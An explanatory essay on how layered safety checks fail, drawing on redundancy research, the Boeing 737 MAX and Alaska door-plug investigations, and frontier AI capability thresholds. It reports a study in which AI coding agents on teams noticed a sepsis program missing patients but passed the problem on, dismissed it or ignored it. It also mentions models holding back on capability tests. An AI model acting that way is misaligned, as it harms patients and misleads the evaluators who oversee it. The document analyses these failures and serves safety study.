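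The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument of this kind about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation could make extra guards increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

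A common-mode error is one fault that defeats several protections at once. For example, an extra guard might help thieves from the inside. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one who does. Social shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman writes that each checker is less thorough when others are also checking. Overcompensation means that people take more risks when they feel better protected. A carmaker might accept a narrower safety margin because five kinds of assessment are still to come.

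Sagan's case rests mainly on theory. In a reply in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as machine parts that don't affect each other's performance. Bunn thinks the point applies to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards. The results supported two of them. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a backfire. Because the simulation assumed Sagan's hypotheses, it can show only what would follow if they were true. Finding out whether people do relax when guards are added requires observing them at work.

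### Experiments on shared checking

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with a factory-like task. According to TechSpot's *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, 42 people spent 90 minutes looking for faults in blurred pictures of circuit boards. They had to hold a mouse tool over an area to sharpen it, which let the researchers track where they looked. Half worked alone, and the other half were told that a robot had already inspected their boards.

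Over five occasions, people working alone found 4.2 defects on average, and those working with the robot found 3.3. Counting one defect per occasion, those with the robot missed 34%, about twice the 16% missed by those working alone. People with a robot partner still moved the tool over the boards much as the others did, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that these people looked less attentively.

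The visible signs of effort in a safety assessment, such as the number of tests run or documents reviewed, don't show how critically people examined the evidence. After learning that the track team had passed the car, an auditor could still go through every page of a simulation report but read it less critically.

The robot may still have helped. If people miss 16% of defects when working alone and 34% of the defects that the robot overlooks, the pair misses fewer than a person alone as long as the robot overlooks less than about 47% of all defects (0.16/0.34). A good robot would easily stay below that for ordinary defects, but it might not for the kind it is worst at finding.

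Cymek had earlier studied pairs of people in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). The concern was that two people may catch no more than one if both neglect the checking. Participants had several tasks at once, including monitoring an automatic system and cross-checking its work. Some did this alone and others shared it with a partner. Cymek also tested whether feedback on individual performance would keep people from leaving the checking to their partner.

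These experiments are good evidence that sharing a check can affect how carefully an individual looks, but weaker evidence about organisations. A volunteer who overlooks a faulty circuit board faces no consequences, whereas a test engineer signs a report and may have to defend it after a crash. But the volunteers had a simple task and knew exactly what to look for. An engineer with a vague question has more excuses to leave it to somebody else, and may never learn that the other team did the same.

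### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can rarely repeat the same project dozens of times with different divisions of labour, but they can with AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task by itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight coders. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, used the same model for every agent in a team, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times.

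In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents could not meet both goals.

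Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable model did not guarantee a safer team, and a small gap on one job did not predict a small gap on the other.

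To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Each coder had one module, and checking the whole program was outside its assignment. Some agents that noticed the harm said another agent should deal with it, argued it didn't matter, or ignored it.

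These differences accounted for much of the sepsis result. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced that gap by 84%, to 4 points. On the news recommender, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act, therefore explains the sepsis result well but the news recommender result poorly. Even the 84% reduction doesn't prove cause, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but only observed whether they tested the program.

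Extra checks did little to close the gap. The researchers tried having separate reviewers approve each coder's work, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically at the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably close the gap either. A written safety specification combined with one coder in charge of the finished program's safety worked best.

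As in a multi-pillar assessment, every agent in the study could do its own part well while nobody checked the whole. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to human organisations. The agents had no careers or legal duties, and models trained to follow instructions closely may keep to their assignments more strictly than engineers would. All the agents in a team also shared one model, and probably its blind spots, so they resemble Eckhardt and Lee's programmers more than the separate methods of a good safety assessment.

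## Assumptions passed between pillars: pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on board died. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered such a false activation and judged it tolerable because it assumed pilots would notice and counter it within seconds. The hazard assessment, simulator sessions, flight tests and training review all relied on this assumption, but none tested it under the conditions the pilots eventually faced.

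### What MCAS did

The function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. The engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

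According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse its movement of the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, the crew had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

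The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors are exposed and often damaged. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a count of at least 216 American reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had first used MCAS on a military tanker, where it took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

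Boeing originally designed the airliner's MCAS to work at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The change made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds. Boeing didn't expect any pilot to respond that quickly, so a slow pilot would have been little worse off than a quick one. Reaching the new limit of 2.5 degrees took 9.3 seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5. The flight recorders show that the first movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion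 Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

### The four-second pilot

The safety question was whether an ordinary airline crew would recognise a false activation of MCAS and counter it in time. Boeing answered it in a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how much protection the design needs. For normal flight, Boeing graded a false activation as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. At that grade, Boeing did not have to connect MCAS to a second sensor.

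The grade depended on assumptions, listed by the NTSB, that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

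In practice, "immediately" meant within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, links this figure to guidance for test flights. Test pilots know when a deliberate failure is coming, so they must wait before correcting it to allow for the time an airline pilot would need, usually one second to recognise the failure and three to react. Manufacturers seem to have used this allowance to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond correctly. Boeing therefore concluded that the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome.

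The team found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

Boeing also had evidence from its own simulator that some pilots might react too slowly. The House committee found a November 2012 email about two pilots who had faced a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote it asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow and raise the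 hazard grade to catastrophic.

Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result. Neither the committee nor Boeing found any record of anyone sending it to the FAA. The "major" grade was for normal flight, so the test doesn't directly contradict it. For the more demanding tight turn, Boeing chose "hazardous", assuming that pilots had been trained to recognise a runaway and would work as a team. But the result showed that how severe the failure was depended on reaction time, and that even a test pilot could take more than twice as long to react as Boeing assumed.

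The "hazardous" grade came with a numerical target, a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing took credit for the aircraft's being in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly) only one-thousandth of the time. That left a much easier target for MCAS itself:

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000

The one-in-a-thousand figure also came from flight-test guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the figure was meant to help engineers choose which handling tests to fly, and that Boeing should not have used it to meet a reliability target.

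### What the simulator left out

Boeing checked its hazard grades by having pilots experience the failure in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the force on the column increase and noticed the nose dropping.

Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to a false activation whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a cause. But on the accident flights, the faulty angle-of-attack reading that caused the activation also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. Neither the simulator sessions nor the safety analysis covered that situation.

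Leaving the cause out of a test is often sensible, since ten causes with the same effect need only one test. Here the cause changed the pilot response that the test was supposed to measure, because a pilot with one symptom may take a very different time to find the right procedure than a pilot with five.

After Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same grade. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the written system safety assessment after Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the certified aircraft had Revision E. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need for an update.

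A separate analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered one worst case, in which one sensor was lost while the other gave a false reading. Boeing already considered this case catastrophic, so it did not reopen the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from a single sensor got no analysis of its own. It had been a lesser problem on the older aircraft, but MCAS made it far more dangerous.

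### How close the flight tests came

One flight test checked whether pilots could control the aircraft when the stabiliser was out of position by the amount it moves in three seconds. Boeing used the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. The MCAS rate would have given 0.81 degrees, still less than a third as far as MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation. Passing this test was therefore little evidence that pilots could handle a false activation.

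On a test flight on 13 June 2016, the pilot found that MCAS kept counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft. According to emails that the House committee obtained, an engineer then asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Another engineer asked whether the trimming problem was a safety issue and was told that it probably wasn't, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and eventually end up badly out of trim.

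On 22 June, a meeting considered both the trimming problem and false sensor readings. The participants agreed to a small change to address the trimming problem. According to the minutes, they concluded that false readings would also trigger other systems, such as the stick shaker, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was needed. They called for no additional flight tests. The hazard simulations had left out the stick shaker, so the participants had no test results for the combined effects they were discussing.

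Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. It had considered several activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct the trim each time. Boeing acknowledged in a December 2018 presentation that this reasoning was in an email summary of the meeting but not in the formal certification records.

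### What the training evaluators were told

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for evaluating manufacturers' assumptions about how crews would respond. A related body, the Flight Standardization Board, decided what training pilots needed. These evaluators would have been well placed to assess pilot response if they had known enough about MCAS.

One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the expanded MCAS. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The email described MCAS as operating only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the expansion, agreed. The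 House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

No formal process required specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree before the description was removed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board had been given so little information that it would not have known anything was missing.

In the hazard assessment, Boeing's engineers relied on trained pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, while in the training review, the evaluators relied on Boeing's description of MCAS as something pilots would hardly ever encounter. But a false MCAS activation did not look much like a standard runaway, because it stopped when the pilot trimmed, started again five seconds later, and came with several alarms. Nobody tested whether pilots who had never heard of MCAS would connect these symptoms with the runaway procedure.

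### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one of them in December 2016. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the other because of errors and simultaneously delegated approval of the corrected version. The MAX was certified that March.

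The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the company's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It did not consider delegation, which is common around the world, unsafe in itself.

| Pillar | What it relied on | Where that came from | What was missing |
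|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Pilots respond correctly within about four seconds | Flight-test guidance and existing pilot training | Evidence from airline crews facing several alarms |
| Simulator sessions | The failure is an unexpected stabiliser movement | Hazard assessment | The sensor fault and its other effects |
| Flight tests | Crews can manage a false or repeated activation | Judgement of engineers and test pilots | A test with a false sensor reading |
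| Training review | MCAS operates only in extreme conditions | Boeing's description | The expansion to lower speeds |
| FAA document review | MCAS is a modest addition to an existing system | Boeing's briefings and documents | One complete account of MCAS |

### Documents in pieces

The documents made these gaps hard to see. Many were revised from documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had done an integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but they were in disconnected groups. Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment used by the crew, so nobody designed tests of how people would cope with it. Boeing also recorded its assumptions separately from its main requirements database, with no obvious way to check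 that they stayed valid as the design changed.

The certification rules also contributed. For an aircraft based on an older model, the manufacturer had to examine what it had changed and whatever those changes affected. The rules did not clearly cover existing parts that could affect a new function, such as the angle-of-attack sensors, which affected MCAS but were neither changed nor affected by it. The team recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

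The FAA can address an unusual question about an aircraft in an issue paper, which it must close before granting the certificate. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically on MCAS. The team believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded one, and that it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team made this judgement already knowing where to look. But with an issue paper, one group would at least have had responsibility for the whole question and the power to delay the certificate.

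### How much depended on the crews

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, but landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew how to deal with it. They used the cutout switches and flew on by hand. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day's crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before losing control.

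The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the first crash the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew moved the switches to cutout while the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Electric power to the stabiliser then apparently came back on, and MCAS activated again.

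When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, American investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report had not adequately examined the crew's performance or the airline's operations. This criticism is partly justified, because the earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could recover, and better handling might have saved the Ethiopian aircraft. Airlines can learn less from an inquiry that leaves this out.

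For certification, Boeing had assumed that ordinary crews would respond correctly and almost at once. The NTSB compared the three flights and found that the crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched the assumption. Both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The crew that succeeded had advice from a third pilot, so its success is poor evidence for what two pilots can do alone in four seconds.

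### Concealment, pressure or hand-off?

Boeing also had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It was competing with a more efficient Airbus, and extra training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. In 2013, according to minutes published by the House committee, Boeing employees warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser.

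Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence, and said it was difficult to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

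Deception explains more of the training review's failure than the hand-off does, because evaluators cannot properly assess a function if the manufacturer misleads them about when it operates.

The hand-off better explains why the hazard assessment and the simulator sessions failed. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft. An honest manufacturer could have followed the same steps. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no violation of the rules. Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing preferred answers that required no redesign, but not why those answers got through the process.

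People also made plain errors, such as the engineer's belief that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty. Engineers often make mistakes like this, and testing exists partly to catch them. Testing missed this one because no test included a faulty sensor.

The question of pilot response did formally have an owner. FAA rules required Boeing's analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action they would have to take, and the FAA could have withheld the certificate. Instead, it accepted an answer to the easier question of whether a pilot could counter a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed to be wrong.

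### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

The NTSB had made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

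1. Require Boeing to consider how all possible alerts would affect pilots' responses on the MAX, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other airliners with American type certificates.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
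5. Make those methods part of the certification rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for systems that help pilots identify the main failure when several alerts appear.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

The fourth and fifth recommendations deal most directly with the hand-off, because they would require manufacturers to test what they had been allowed to assume. But the NTSB cannot make the FAA act on them, and it cannot hold up a certificate itself.

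Congress went further in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA had allowed Boeing to assess its own assumptions about human behaviour, but for critical design features it must now review and validate such assumptions before it delegates the safety assessment.

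The limit on delegation has a weakness because it covers only features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. MCAS would have qualified because its failure in tight turns was graded "hazardous". But a manufacturer that assumes pilots will always respond quickly may grade a dangerous function as only "major", and the FAA might then never examine that assumption. The duty to disclose is a useful second safeguard because it does not depend on the grade.

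In August 2024, the FAA also adopted a new rule on system safety assessments, with updated guidance. The rule drew on an advisory group's 2001 recommendations, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team had urged the FAA to speed it up. It makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems, but assessments still need realistic figures for how pilots behave. The review team had proposed that manufacturers supply validated pilot recognition and reaction times for each failure, taking into account everything else the crew would see, hear and feel at the time.

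## Checks that start only when another check raises a flag

Whether the FAA must validate assumptions about pilots depends on how severely the manufacturer itself grades a failure. This is a triggered check, in which one pillar acts only when another raises a flag. Without a flag, nobody does the second check, and people can easily mistake the lack of a flag for evidence of safety.

### What silence is worth

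Suppose a simulation team runs 1,000 traffic scenarios, and a track team stages only those in which the simulated car nearly crashes. The real car would have trouble with 100 of the 1,000. The simulation flags 90 of these and 180 harmless ones, so the track team stages 270 scenarios instead of 1,000, which is the reason for using a trigger. Ten of the 730 unflagged scenarios are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is about 1.4%, down from 10% before the simulation.

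The reduction depends on three premises: the simulation covered the scenario, it would probably have flagged a real danger, and the track team would have received the flag and acted on it.

If the simulation team left out police officers, the lack of a flag about them is not evidence of safety, and the risk stays at 10%. If the team included them but the simulation flags only half of the dangerous scenarios, 50 of the 770 unflagged scenarios (6.5%) are dangerous. If someone loses a flag between the two teams, a scenario that looked dangerous in simulation goes untested. In all three cases, the track team sees no flag, so it can't tell them apart.

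Improving the second check cannot make up for a weak trigger. Let s be the share of dangers that the first check flags, and d the share of flagged dangers that the second check then finds. The share that the scheme misses is:

1 − s × d

If the first pillar flags 90% of the dangers (s = 0.9) and the track team finds 95% of those flagged (d = 0.95), the two together miss 14.5%. Even a perfect track team would still miss 10%. If the same track team staged all 1,000 scenarios, it would miss only 5%. A triggered pillar misses every danger that the pillar before it misses, including those it would have found easily.

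### The missing door plug bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 cabin as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit that the airline's seating layout does not need. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over earlier flights and came free on this one.

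The bolts had been in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug. The fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace them, but only Boeing staff could open the plug to give Spirit's mechanics access.

Boeing's rules required a removal record for the part. Creating one cancels the part's earlier quality approvals. The record also lists the steps for reinstalling it and requires signatures, including an inspector's. The inspection therefore depended on someone creating the record, usually the person who removed the part.

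Nobody created a record for the plug. A manager had seen the need for one, since an entry in the factory's message tracker on 17 September read "a removal needs to [be] written first". Somebody opened the plug the next morning, while the only door team member with experience of the job was on leave. Somebody closed it on the evening of 19 September, when no door team members were on duty, without refitting the bolts. Employees discussing the cabin interior that evening exchanged a photograph that showed three of the four bolt positions empty. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug.

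On 20 September, when wall panels already covered the plug, an inspector gave final approval to the job that included the rivet repair. She later told investigators that she did this without looking at the aircraft, checking only that every step of the rivet repair had been signed off. The signatures were complete because no document listed the bolts.

Boeing's inspectors had caught the problem with the rivets because the rivets had a record. On 6 September, a Spirit mechanic recorded that he had replaced them, but the inspectors found that somebody had "just painted over" them. When Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, Boeing rejected that too. The inspectors had no such record to prompt a check of the bolts, which were far more important to safety.

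A second trigger for reinspection also failed. When workers cannot finish a job on schedule, they apply a "short stamp" to show which part they have completed. On this job, they stamped everything except the final step, without making clear what remained. If they had marked each step that needed repeating after the rivet repair, someone would have had to reinspect the area, including for open holes. The NTSB concluded that this reinspection might have led someone to notice the missing bolts.

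### What the audits had already found

Boeing had known for years that employees did not always create removal records. Its instruction for doing so was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction was involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised seven. Boeing's internal audits also found repeated cases of unauthorised part removal.

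The company responded with revisions, workshops, training and reminders, including one about the paperwork on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before somebody opened the plug. The FAA accepted each corrective action. These measures were meant to make employees raise the flag more reliably. They did not provide for an inspection when an employee failed to raise it, although the audits had shown that this happened.

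The FAA's audits could have given the false impression that the problem had gone away. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but cited the removal instruction in none of them. The inspectors knew about the instruction's history, but the NTSB found that the FAA's planning and records systems could not identify repeated problems with a particular process. The agency also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case.

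A January 2024 review of Boeing's production records found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a door plug, all with the required removal record. A search of the records can find only openings that somebody documented, so this result does not show that workers always created the required record. The search did not find the opening on the Alaska aircraft.

Physical inspection gave better evidence. After the accident, the FAA grounded similar 737-9s until operators had checked their door plugs. The operators checked nearly 170 aircraft and found all four bolts in place in every plug. Missing bolts were evidently rare, but records may have been missing more often, because a mechanic who skips the paperwork can still put the bolts back.

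Boeing has since added an inspection of the plug's bolts on every new aircraft, whether or not anyone has reported opening the plug. The FAA approved the production instructions for this inspection in November 2024. Boeing and Spirit also designed extra retention devices that must be engaged before the wall panels will fit, and lanyards that leave a removed bolt hanging in view. In May 2025, Boeing was still working towards certification of these design changes and expected to introduce them in 2026.

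Reinspecting everything would be impractical on an aircraft with thousands of components, so for most parts, reinspection still depends on a removal record. Boeing now allows only employees with additional training to create these records. This should produce better records, but it also means fewer people can trigger an inspection.

### From test result to safeguards in frontier AI

Frontier AI companies use triggers called capability thresholds to decide how strongly to protect a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have specified safeguards. Examples are being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. As in the factory, the aim is to save the expensive measures for the cases that need them.

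A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put stronger safeguards in place and check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

Since October 2024, the policy had also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the thresholds, rather than a pass on tests fixed in advance. This improves on the factory's system, in which the aircraft could move on because the removal record was missing. Under the policy, missing evidence would count against releasing the model with weaker safeguards.

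Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and follows a complete rewrite that February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. Both companies make the decisions themselves:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Internal experts assess the models and draft a risk report | Staff and outside experts run benchmarks and hands-on assessments |
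| Decide whether a model has crossed a threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | The company rates the model "High" or "Critical" under a process overseen by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Apply safeguards | The measures that the company has planned for that threshold | Before release for High, and also during development for Critical |
| Decide whether the safeguards are enough | The same two officers, with the board and a trust in some cases | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides |

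Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to protect the company's public mission, must approve a risk report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework used early-warning tests with an alert level set below the dangerous one, to give the company time to prepare.

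Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds does not necessarily trigger every measure the company thinks the danger calls for. Its policy lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry make such a team unlikely to bypass safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

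Anthropic explains the difference by arguing that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but the difference means that even a correct flag can lead to a weaker response than the company recommends.

Some thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic concedes that the one for AI that automates AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include such automation. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly accelerates research but other factors slow it, leaving overall progress steady. The policy still uses this threshold as a trigger for outside review, which is compulsory only when a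 risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can request a review in other cases.

### When a test can no longer rule out danger

Many capability tests use tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity. A model that can't write an attack for a known software flaw is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one, so a low score is reassuring unless the model recognised the test and held back. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Once every new model scores near the maximum, the test no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, just as a simulation that flagged all 1,000 scenarios would not help the track team choose which to test.

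Anthropic was getting close to this position in February 2026, when it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

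If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise has a more practical trigger than the original threshold, because comparing two models is usually easier than deciding whether one of them could do a junior researcher's entire job.

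### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a perfect test score as part of the evidence for classifying its model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

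Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. This result did not settle the question, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and a perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI was also worried that the model might have seen the test material during training.

It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

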